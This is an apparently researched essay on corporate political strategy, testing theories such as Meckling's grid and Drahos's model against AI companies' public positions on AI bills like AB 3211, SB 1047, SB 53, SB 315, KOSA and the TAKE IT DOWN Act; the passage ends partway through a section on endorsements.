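# Why Companies Support Some AI Laws and Fight Others: Theories of Corporate Political Strategy

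## Which AI laws companies have backed and which they have fought

Research on corporate political strategy examines how firms try to shape the laws that bind them through lobbying, campaign spending, trade associations and public endorsements of bills. Companies that build artificial intelligence have had many bills to take positions on. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites counts by the National Conference of State Legislatures showing that state lawmakers introduced 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

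The five companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; Google, whose parent company is Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI. In 2024 and 2025, several of them publicly supported laws against specific abuses of AI, such as deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or voices), but opposed laws on how developers build and test the most capable models. OpenAI did both in California. Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) reported in August 2024 that the company backed AB 3211, a bill on labelling AI-made content, when it had already joined the industry's backlash against SB 1047, a bill on safety testing.

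### Terms

A narrow harm law targets one specific harm from AI, such as intimate deepfakes, copied voices or chatbots that endanger children. A frontier rule places duties on developers of the most capable AI models because those models could cause catastrophic harm. Some bills fit these categories only loosely. The sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) wrote it for social media, but it counts as a narrow harm law here because it targets harms to children and AI companies have taken sides on it.

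A company endorses a bill when it says publicly, in its own name and while the bill is pending, that lawmakers should pass it. OpenAI clearly did this in its *Memorandum of Support* for a New York bill on AI-made child sexual abuse material, where it said it "strongly supports" the bill. Support for only parts of a bill is weaker, and praise after the vote is weaker still because it can no longer help the bill through the legislature. Meta, for example, called California's SB 53 a step in the right direction only after lawmakers had passed it. In California, organisations can also take conditional positions, such as "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended".

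A company's position can differ from its trade association's, and from its own position on an earlier text of the same bill. These positions are easily confused, as with AB 3211, California's AI watermarking bill. In April 2024 a trade group representing Microsoft and Adobe called the bill "unworkable", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft support California bill requiring watermarks on AI content*. Another association, TechNet, agreed with the bill's intent but objected to its "overly prescriptive" requirements in *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis, *AB 3211 (Wicks)*, lists several trade associations as registered opponents, but no AI company. By late August OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe backed the bill, according to Jackson's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California’s AI Watermarking Bill* (2024).

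Microsoft backed AB 3211 and its trade group fought it, but these positions don't conflict because they addressed different versions of the bill. CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) tracks the changes. Earlier versions required a "maximally indelible" watermark, quick reports of flaws to the state and annual risk reports checked by outside auditors, with fines of up to $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever was greater. The August 23 version required provenance data (a machine-readable record of where content came from), dropped the audited reports and capped the fine for an intentional or grossly negligent violation at $100,000.

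### What the ten bills require

The narrow harm laws:

- AB 3211 (California, 2024) would have required providers of generative AI to attach provenance data to synthetic content, and large online platforms to label it.
- The TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, signed in 2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, deepfakes included, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request.
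- The NO FAKES Act (federal, reintroduced in 2025) would give people a right over digital replicas of their own voice and likeness, enforceable against those who make or distribute unauthorised copies.
- KOSA (federal, first introduced in 2022) would, in the Senate version that Godoy (2026) described for Reuters, oblige social media platforms to take reasonable care that features such as infinite scrolling do not harm minors, for instance by making them use the platform compulsively.
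- SB 243 (California, signed in 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human, to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to add protections for minors.
- AB 1064 (California, vetoed in 2025) would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbot could foreseeably do them certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

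The frontier rules:

- SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) would have required developers of powerful models, and firms supplying the computing power to train them, to put safeguards in place against "critical harms", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).
- SB 53 (California, signed in 2025) requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put at 15 days after the event, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.
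- SB 315 (Illinois, signed in July 2026) imposes similar duties and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.
- The FRONTIER Act (federal, introduced in July 2026) would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

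### The positions

"Unknown" in the table means that the company has no documented public position of its own. The company may not be neutral, since it can lobby in private or through an association.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3211 (harm) | Support, Aug 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Support, Aug 2024 | Opposed earlier text, Apr–June 2024 |
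| TAKE IT DOWN Act (harm) | Unknown | Unknown | Support, Apr 2025 | Support, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| NO FAKES Act (harm) | Support, 2024 | Unknown | Support, Apr 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| KOSA (harm) | Support, May 2026 | Unknown | No endorsement, Mar 2024; lobbied against it, 2024 | Oppose, 2024 and 2025; reportedly dropped opposition, 2026 | Support, by Mar 2024 | NetChoice opposed |
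| SB 243 (harm) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Opposed an early text, 2025 |
| AB 1064 (harm) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Opposed, 2025 |
| SB 1047 (frontier) | Oppose, Aug 2024 | Support if amended, July 2024; favourable but no endorsement, Aug 2024 | Oppose unless amended, 2024 | Oppose, 2024 | Unknown | Opposed, 2024 |
| SB 53 (frontier) | Oppose, 2025 | Support, Sept 2025 | Unknown | Praised it after passage, Sept 2025 | Unknown | Opposed, 2025 |
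| SB 315 (frontier) | Support, May 2026 | Support, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | TechNet objected to audits, May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (frontier) | Supports parts, Sept 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The best-documented positions are those the companies stated themselves. OpenAI endorsed both KOSA and SB 315 in *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of its policy newsletter. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, confirms the KOSA endorsement and dates it to May 13. The Nexus of Privacy's *Business is business* quotes a post in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company "supports this legislation", meaning KOSA. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* includes Anthropic's statement supporting SB 53, in which the company said it would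 have preferred federal rules but "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The same page lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has summarised the letters companies wrote about SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic raised concerns, and the bill's author softened it. Anthropic's chief executive then told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but stopped short of asking him to sign it.

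Google's position on KOSA is less clear. *Congress moves forward on kids online safety*, a news item from March 2024, lists other child safety bills that Google endorsed, but not KOSA. By that December, Alphabet and Meta were leading a "fierce tech lobby" that held the bill up in the House, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Now Is the Time for Congress* (2024). Press reports say Meta later shifted its position on KOSA, and Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) links the shift to a proposed deal that would also have displaced state AI laws. The version of KOSA matters here too, because the text the House passed in June 2026 lacks the "duty of care" that the Senate's sponsors want, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

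Similarly, the FRONTIER Act entry may not mean that OpenAI supports the whole bill. At a roundtable in Washington, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's independent audits, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as support for "parts of" the bill.

### Four features on which the laws tend to differ

Harm laws usually spread duties over many parties, while frontier rules concentrate them on a few developers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to both the person who posts an image and the platform that hosts it, and AB 3211 would have covered AI providers, makers of recording devices and any platform with a million or more users in California. SB 315 applies only to frontier firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names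 OpenAI and Anthropic among them. SB 1047 was broader than its successors. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, it placed obligations on computing providers and even auditors, while SB 53 binds only model developers.

The two kinds of law also differ in what triggers liability. Under a typical harm law, liability follows an identifiable event, such as someone posting an image or a platform ignoring a request to take it down. A frontier developer can break the law without anyone being hurt, by failing to publish a framework, file a report or submit to an audit. These duties are deliberately aimed at unlikely catastrophes. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan give California's threshold as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The contrast is only a tendency, since AB 3211 would have penalised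 missing provenance data whether or not the content deceived anyone, and KOSA's duty of care is preventive.

Under frontier rules, the costs of writing a safety framework and paying for a yearly audit are mostly fixed, meaning they do not grow in proportion to a company's size. The cost of removing images on request, or of labelling whatever users upload, rises with every additional user. On this feature alone, a very large company might be expected to prefer frontier rules. The fines do not obviously change that. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum under SB 315 at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little to a company large enough to be covered. The same reasoning would not have applied to SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS counts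 that provision among the bill's most controversial, and none of the newer state bills it examined contains it.

How likely a bill looked to pass is the least clear-cut of the four. Harm bills often drew lopsided votes. AB 3211 passed the California Assembly 62–0, and an earlier version of KOSA passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025). Yet AB 3211 died on the inactive file on August 31, 2024, five days after the news of OpenAI's support, and KOSA stalled in the House. Some frontier rules drew equally lopsided votes. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) records committee votes of 13–0, 13–0 and 6–0, and SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously and drew only five votes against in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. A lopsided early vote is therefore poor evidence of what a company expected when it chose its position.

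### How well the pattern holds

The claim that AI companies back harm laws and fight frontier rules fits 2024 and 2025 best. In those two years, the table lists nine documented company positions on harm bills, seven of them in support. On frontier rules, OpenAI, Google and Meta account for four positions, all opposed, excluding Meta's late praise for SB 53. But 30 of the 50 company entries are unknown, and the gaps are not random. Anthropic has no documented position on any of the six harm bills, and Microsoft has none on any of the four frontier rules. Only OpenAI, Google and Meta have documented positions on both kinds of law, so the claim describes only those three firms. The table also covers bills that drew attention, and a wider sample might look different.

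There are three exceptions. First, companies fought some harm bills: Meta and Alphabet worked against KOSA, and trade associations opposed AB 1064. Second, Anthropic supported SB 53 and SB 315. It backed SB 315 after amendments that, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Third, OpenAI began to back frontier rules in 2026 while others in the industry still resisted them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes heavy lobbying against SB 315 in which OpenAI and Anthropic took no part.

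OpenAI's change of position is hard to explain as a response to lighter frontier rules. The company opposed SB 53, which was already far lighter than SB 1047, and the following year endorsed an Illinois bill that closely follows SB 53 but is stricter because it adds compulsory audits. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) gives OpenAI's own reason, that states can build a national standard step by step by passing matching laws. Such stated reasons are evidence about a company's strategy, but companies also use them to advance it.

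Scholars of business and politics have several explanations for why a firm supports a rule that binds it. The rule may cost the firm little, prevent a stricter one, or be coming anyway. It may also burden competitors more, or help replace many state laws with a single federal one. Any of these could explain why OpenAI backed AB 3211 but fought SB 1047. Which of them can also explain Meta's fight against KOSA, Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315?

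## Reactive, anticipatory and proactive political strategies

All of these explanations treat a company's position on a bill as a choice, and management scholars have sorted such choices into types since at least 1980. The types help in judging how much power business has. In *Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012), the political scientist Lee Drutman argues that companies are pushing for changes of their own, and that growth in lobbying is therefore a sign of more influence than it would be if they were responding to government threats.

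### Three classifications

In 1980 the economist Murray Weidenbaum described three ways in which a company can deal with public policy. It can react by adjusting to a rule after it arrives, anticipate the rule by changing its plans beforehand, or try to shape the rule, for instance by lobbying. These types form a single scale from passive to active. The labels vary between textbooks, and *Business and Government Relations* uses reactive, interactive and proactive. On any such scale, lobbying to pass a bill and lobbying to kill it count as equally active.

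Hillman and Hitt (1999), in *Corporate political strategy formulation*, split the choice of political strategy into three decisions. First, a company chooses between a transactional approach, in which it takes up each issue as it arises, and a relational one, in which it maintains lasting ties with policymakers across many issues. Second, it decides whether to act alone or collectively, for example through a trade association. Third, it chooses its means, which can be information (such as lobbying, testimony and commissioned research), financial incentives (such as campaign contributions) or constituency building (getting voters, employees or customers to press lawmakers on the company's behalf). Hillman and Hitt also identify features of companies and political institutions that make each option more likely, so their scheme predicts how a company will take part but not which side it will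 be on.

The delivery company UPS used several of these means at once against federal rules on workplace ergonomics, as de Figueiredo (2009) recounts in *Integrated Political Strategy*. It opposed the rules for ten years at the federal workplace safety agency, where the fight produced tens of thousands of pages of evidence and comment. It also became one of the largest contributors to federal candidates, spent millions of dollars on lobbying and went to court. UPS and the wider business lobby had won by early 2001, after Congress passed a law that stopped the rules.

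Campaign money is a poor guide to a company's position on any one bill. Many older studies seemed to show that contributions buy votes, but according to de Figueiredo, that effect disappeared when Ansolabehere and colleagues accounted for how companies choose which politicians to fund. By 2009, the dominant view was that contributions buy access, meaning a meeting where the company can make its case.

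Oliver and Holzinger (2008), in *The effectiveness of strategic political management*, name four strategies. These differ in whether the company complies with policy or tries to influence it, and in whether it wants to protect value it already has or create new value:

| | Protect existing value | Create new value |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Reactive | Anticipatory |
| Influence | Defensive | Proactive |

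According to a proposal quoted in *Corporate Political Strategy*, reactive companies succeed through efficiency and legitimacy, and anticipatory companies through reputation and the advantage of moving first. Defensive companies succeed by protecting their assets and market position, and proactive companies by getting institutions to redefine their demands to suit the company. The proposal is meant to explain when each strategy works, but it can't be used to predict which one a company will choose in response to a particular bill.

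Authors also define the labels differently. Kim and Darnall (2016), in *Business as a Collaborative Partner*, use the same four words but sort companies by whether they are politically active and support the social goal behind a rule. Their proactive company is both active and supportive, and it wants a demanding rule because competitors would easily meet a weak one. If a company lobbies to replace a strict bill with a vague one so that it can open up a new market, it is proactive in Oliver and Holzinger's sense but defensive in Kim and Darnall's.

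### A grid for predicting positions

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, set out to explain which position a company takes in the first place. The article's grid combines a rule's effect on the company with the regulatory pressure the company perceives:

| | Low perceived pressure | High perceived pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Company would lose | Opposition | Hedging |
| Company would gain | Non-participation | Support |

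Meckling examined the grid by studying the strategies companies used while the European Union was creating its Emissions Trading Scheme, a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) later restated the grid and explained the reasoning behind each cell. A company that would lose from a rule opposes it while the political environment is unfavourable to the rule. Once the rule looks likely, the company hedges by backing a moderate version to try to avoid a harsher one, which is preemptive accommodation. In the 1990s, for example, European makers of PVC plastic lobbied for a self-regulation programme when the European Commission and Parliament were calling for drastic cuts in heavy-metal stabilisers. A company that would gain from a rule supports it when the political environment is favourable. In a hostile environment, it may stay out of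 the fight because speaking up could harm it and would probably achieve little.

Vormedal and Meckling also distinguish between a company's interest, its preferences and its position. The interest is mainly profit. The preferences rank the available policies by how well they serve that interest, and the position is what the company states publicly. A company that hedges takes a position that departs from its first preference, so they call hedging "strategic support", in contrast to the "sincere support" of a company that gains from the policy. The two may look identical when a company endorses a policy, but they should differ later, because strategic support can quickly turn back into opposition when the political environment changes.

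The same distinction helps explain why companies change their minds. A regulatory threat, an activist campaign or a shift among its peers puts more pressure on a company, and can turn it from an opponent into a hedger. A new law or technology changes what the company stands to gain, and can turn it into a sincere supporter. For example, after Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for Europe-wide rules on the same emissions. OpenAI's move from opposing SB 53 in 2025 to endorsing SB 315 in 2026 could be either kind of change.

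### Pressure from investors, activists and other companies

*Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) builds on Vormedal and Meckling's work with a model that has three drivers: the rule's economic effect on the company, how inevitable the rule looks, and pressure from stakeholders. The stakeholders include investors, activists, politicians and the company's allies in its industry. They can change what a company really wants, if it comes to believe that a rule would repair the whole industry's reputation. They can also change what it is willing to say in public. A company's support or opposition may therefore be either genuine or strategic.

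Meckling's grid omits strategic opposition, in which a company privately wants a rule but publicly goes along with its industry's resistance. Drahos found examples among American oil and gas companies, whose positions on federal methane rules he traced from 2014 to 2021 using internal documents and 71 confidential interviews. Under President Obama, a few companies privately favoured the rules, but none supported them publicly. "We weren't going to take on API," one executive recalled, meaning the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. Companies that spoke up on particular provisions could be shut out of association meetings.

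Many others sincerely opposed the rules, partly because they feared that any sign of support would bring more regulation. Drahos calls this "precipitation risk", a factor that earlier models had left out. It means that a company's position can change the outcome it is trying to predict.

When the Trump administration moved to repeal the rules, the industry split. Twelve companies publicly supported federal regulation, starting with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. By then, finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and investors had grown more insistent. In late 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets had backed a letter to oil and gas companies. By August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion were asking companies to support continued federal regulation. The American Petroleum Institute also supported federal regulation after President Biden took office and the return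 of the rules looked inevitable.

Read narrowly, Meckling's grid predicts that companies will either oppose regulation or stay out when regulatory pressure is low. Pressure from Washington was low during the Trump years because the government was repealing the rules, yet twelve companies supported regulation. Drahos can account for them because his model also counts pressure from investors and activists. Vormedal and Meckling had already widened the pressure axis to include the whole political environment, including public opinion and other interest groups. The wider axis fits more cases, but it also gives researchers more ways to find pressure once they know how a company acted.

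Investors can also push companies to oppose regulation. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) compared American energy-related companies and found that those listed on the stock market opposed climate policy more than similar private ones. Finnegan and Meckling argue that this is because climate policy costs money now and pays off later, while many shareholders want profits soon. AI safety rules may involve a similar trade-off, but a stock market listing cannot explain every disagreement over them. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 53 in 2025, when neither was listed.

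Drahos codes a company that stays silent as sharing its trade association's position, whether sincerely or not. This rule would help fill gaps in the record on AI bills, but it is risky. It would have coded Microsoft as an opponent of AB 3211 in April 2024, four months before the company backed the amended bill.

### Three AI bills in each scheme

OpenAI is the best example because it took public positions on both kinds of law and changed its stance on one kind. It backed the labelling bill AB 3211 but opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, then endorsed SB 315 in May 2026.

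| Scheme | AB 3211 (deepfakes, 2024) | SB 1047 (frontier, 2024) | SB 315 (frontier, 2026) | Predicts the position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidenbaum | Shaping | Shaping | Shaping | No |
| Hillman and Hitt | Information, in its own name | Information, in its own name | Information, in its own name | No, only the means |
| Oliver and Holzinger | Defensive or proactive, depending on the motive | Defensive | Defensive or proactive, depending on the motive | No |
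| Meckling | Hedging, if the bill was a loss and pressure was high | Opposition if pressure was low, hedging if it was high | Hedging, if the bill was a loss and pressure was high | Yes, once someone has measured both axes |
| Drahos | Strategic support, if outside pressure was strong | Opposition, if industry pressure was stronger | Strategic or genuine support, if outside pressure was strong | Yes, once someone has measured all three drivers |

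Neither Weidenbaum's scale nor Hillman and Hitt's scheme distinguishes the two bills OpenAI supported from the one it fought. Oliver and Holzinger's categories separate the opposition to SB 1047 from an endorsement meant to create new value, but applying them requires knowing what OpenAI did and why. Its endorsement of SB 315 was defensive if it was meant to protect OpenAI's existing business from something worse, but proactive if it was meant to win new customers by earning their trust.

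Meckling's grid is different because a researcher can fill it in before the company states its position. Each of the three bills would have imposed a cost on OpenAI: AB 3211 required provenance data, SB 1047 required the ability to shut a model down completely, and SB 315 required a yearly audit. If no benefit outweighed these costs, OpenAI belongs in the top row of the grid for all three bills, and its position on each should depend only on pressure.

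The votes on AB 3211 and SB 315 were lopsided, so pressure was arguably high. The theory predicts that a company will hedge under high pressure, and OpenAI's endorsements of both bills fit that prediction. SB 1047 fits less easily. OpenAI opposed it instead of hedging, even though the bill had already passed the state Senate, which also suggests high pressure. The prediction holds only if OpenAI expected the bill to fail anyway, for instance because the governor might veto it.

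Drahos's model offers another explanation for OpenAI's change in position. OpenAI and trade associations both opposed SB 1047, but in 2026 OpenAI endorsed a bill whose audits TechNet objected to. Drahos expects companies to split from their industry in this way when they can easily absorb a rule's costs and are under intense outside pressure to support it. That would explain the change if outside pressure on OpenAI grew between 2024 and 2026, but the endorsement itself does not prove that it did.

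### The circularity objection

This last problem affects every theory that relies on perceived pressure. Someone might say that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 because it felt threatened, and then cite the endorsement as evidence of the threat. Used this way, the grid can never be wrong, because every endorsement by a company that stands to lose would count as proof of high pressure, and every refusal as proof of low pressure.

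Vormedal and Meckling concede that the threshold at which a company changes position is hard to specify in theory, because companies of different size, age, leadership, ownership and culture interpret the same political environment differently. Meckling also describes the grid as probabilistic, so one company in the wrong cell does not refute it. Both allowances are reasonable, but together they make it easy to explain away a failed prediction, especially with a record as small as the one on AI bills.

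Drahos has better evidence than most, but his case also shows how much these ratings depend on judgement. The Obama administration was certain to adopt its methane rules, yet he rates their inevitability as low because lawsuits might still have overturned them. That is defensible, but if companies had supported the rules in those years, another researcher could have defended a high rating equally well. His rating for the Biden years is much harder to dispute because it rests on facts that anyone could have recorded without knowing what the oil companies would do: Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, a simple majority was enough to restore the rules, and the main legal challenges had run their course.

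So the objection applies more to careless use of the grid than to the grid itself, because perceived pressure is a belief that researchers can estimate from what the company could have known at the time.

### Measuring pressure independently

Researchers need to estimate the regulatory threat, which is how likely the company thinks a stricter rule is to pass if the company does nothing. Whether a bill becomes law is a bad measure of this threat, because the company's own lobbying may have affected the outcome. For example, SB 1047 was vetoed after OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it, so the veto does not prove that the threat had been weak. Researchers should therefore use only evidence that predates the company's statement, and should record that evidence before they look up the company's position.

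A bill's stage is the simplest place to start. For a bill that has passed one chamber, a researcher can count how many comparable bills became law in the same state. The count should include the governor's decision, since SB 1047 passed both chambers but was vetoed.

Vote margins are easy to collect but are a poor measure of political pressure on their own. If passing a chamber, or passing a committee by a wide margin, counts as high pressure, then pressure was high on all four state bills on which OpenAI took a position, setting aside whether each vote came before or after its statement. If all four bills were also losses for the company, the grid predicts hedging every time. OpenAI supported AB 3211 and SB 315 but opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, so the prediction is right half the time. A better measure would also record whether the bill's opponents could still hope for a veto, major amendments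 or a successful lawsuit.

Polls can show how much the public cares about an issue only if the questions are specific. General worry about AI was the same for AB 3211 and SB 1047 in August 2024, so it can't explain why OpenAI treated them differently. A useful poll would compare support for content labels with support for safety testing, and measure whether either issue would affect how people vote.

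*The Attractiveness of Political Markets* (Bonardi, Hillman and Keim, 2005) explains why votes matter here. Most people know little about most policies, because learning about them takes effort and one person can hardly change the outcome. Companies therefore face fewer rivals on issues that do not feature in elections, and are more likely to get their way. The paper also considers whether an issue is new or concerns an existing policy, and whether its costs and benefits fall on a few groups or on many. Researchers can record all of this before any company takes a side. However, the theory is about when companies enter politics, so predicting which side they take would also require a measure of what each company stands to gain or lose.

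The methane case suggests using dated letters from investors and public campaigns by activists to measure stakeholder pressure. Measuring a company's opposition separately from its public statements also helps. Finnegan and Meckling did this with campaign contributions, and checked the results against lobbying spending and membership of coalitions opposed to climate policy. Contributions were a useful measure because the two American parties were so far apart on climate between 2012 and 2020. They would be much less informative about a bill like SB 315, which hardly any legislator voted against.

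A bill's prospects are the same for every company, so even a perfect measure of them could not by itself explain why companies take different positions on the same bill. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and Anthropic supported it, though both faced the same legislature, governor and public. The companies must have differed in how they judged the situation, in the burden the bill would place on them, or in whom they most needed to please.

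## Supporting rules that cost the supporter little

The simplest explanation is that companies support rules that would burden them little and oppose rules that would burden them heavily. A more complex theory is useful only if it explains something this one can't. The simple explanation also has an advantage over theories of perceived pressure, because a researcher can identify many of a rule's burdens from its text before the company takes a position.

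### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted rules by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few identifiable groups or on the population at large. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, lists the four kinds of politics that result:

| | Benefits spread out | Benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Costs spread out | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
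| Costs concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

The concept of entrepreneurial politics assumes that people mostly organise only when they have a lot at stake. It describes a rule that would benefit the whole public but that a few companies would pay for. Those companies therefore fight the rule, and a politician or campaigner has to rouse the public to support it.

Frontier rules fit this cell well, since a handful of developers bear the costs and everyone gains from a lower risk of catastrophe. Narrow harm laws are harder to place. Anyone could become the victim of an intimate deepfake, so the benefits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act are widely spread. The people it punishes are scattered and unlikely to form a lobby, but it also requires platforms to remove the images. The NO FAKES Act is closer to interest group politics, because performers, record labels and film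 studios stand to gain the most and platforms would bear much of the cost.

Wilson's cells describe the politics around a whole rule. Predicting one company's position also requires knowing who ends up bearing the rule's costs. A company that builds models but hosts little user content pays almost nothing under either deepfake law.

DeLong reports an objection from another reviewer, Schuck, that often nobody knows how a rule's costs and benefits will fall. This is a bigger problem for frontier rules, because a developer can only guess how often a safety rule will delay a new model, whereas a platform can estimate what it costs to remove an image.

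### Public attention

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) adds another variable, salience, which is how much attention the general public pays to an issue. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. According to a summary on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, *Quiet politics* (2011), business leaders generally got the rules they preferred because the subject rarely interested voters. Culpepper attributes their success to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, not campaign donations. Higher salience weakens their influence because politicians can then win or lose votes over the issue. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

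Chatbots that harm children and sexual deepfakes of women and girls are easy to understand and make people angry. If Culpepper is right, companies had a poor chance of defeating laws against them, and open opposition would have been embarrassing. Companies should do better on frontier rules, where much of the argument is about matters few voters follow, such as what an audit must cover.

High salience does not guarantee that business will lose. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) mentions a Swiss inheritance tax proposal that business associations helped defeat by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies. KOSA stalled in the House even though it was about children. Voters also have to agree on what went wrong. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation, according to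 a *Prospect* magazine article about a later book by Culpepper and Lee. Intimate deepfakes caused no such split. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the Senate passed unanimously.

Even a bill that gets a lot of public attention has parts that hardly anyone reads. Voters may care whether deepfake pornography is illegal without caring how the law defines a "covered platform". A company can therefore support the purpose of a bill in public and still bargain over who pays for it.

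### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The criminal penalties in the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) apply to whoever knowingly publishes a prohibited intimate image, whether it is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

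The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email and broadband providers. A platform must take down a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. It does not have to search for unreported images, and it is not liable if it removes a lawful image in good faith.

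Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part of the act and wrote to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, among others, shortly before announcing that enforcement had begun (FTC, 2026). A violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

The act gives companies that make image generators no duties merely for making the tool, so they have little need for a safe harbour, and the act doesn't give them one. Even when the FTC warned twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs, it objected to their lack of a process for removing images from their platforms.

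The costs could still be substantial for some platforms. *Digital Replicas, Part III*, by the open-internet advocacy group Public Knowledge, warned that the removal duty might extend to private messaging and cloud storage. Some of these services can't see what their users send because it is end-to-end encrypted. Meta owns one of them, WhatsApp, but still endorsed the act.

### What the NO FAKES Act would require

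The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as it came out of committee in June 2026, would let people sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica of them available to the public. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work. A platform that had tried in good faith to comply with the act would owe at least $25,000. A platform that had not tried would owe as much as $750,000 per work, or more if the actual damages were higher.

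A platform could avoid liability by removing a replica "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" after receiving a notice. The bill sets no limit in hours. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to block later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint, but would have no general duty to monitor what users post.

Toolmakers get an explicit safe harbour, so a company would not be liable for replicas that other people publish simply because its product can make them. It would lose this protection only if the product was designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. The July 2024 text already had a similar safe harbour, according to the *NO FAKES Act section by section* (2024), but it excluded products for making unauthorised replicas in general. The 2026 text narrows that exclusion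 to products for making replicas of "specifically identified" people, which should leave fewer toolmakers open to liability.

### Who endorsed the two laws

Most of the technology companies that endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act were platforms that would have to carry out the removals it requires. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Bumble, Match Group, IBM and TechNet as early supporters. The committee's *ICYMI* reproduces a 2025 letter in which Meta, Amazon, Google, X Corp. and several trade groups urged the House to pass the act.

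In their stated reasons for supporting the act, the companies blamed users. The joint letter said the act would "hold bad actors accountable", and Microsoft said it wanted to help victims and punish perpetrators. Meta also advertised its work on StopNCII.org and Take It Down, two services that help people stop intimate images of themselves from spreading.

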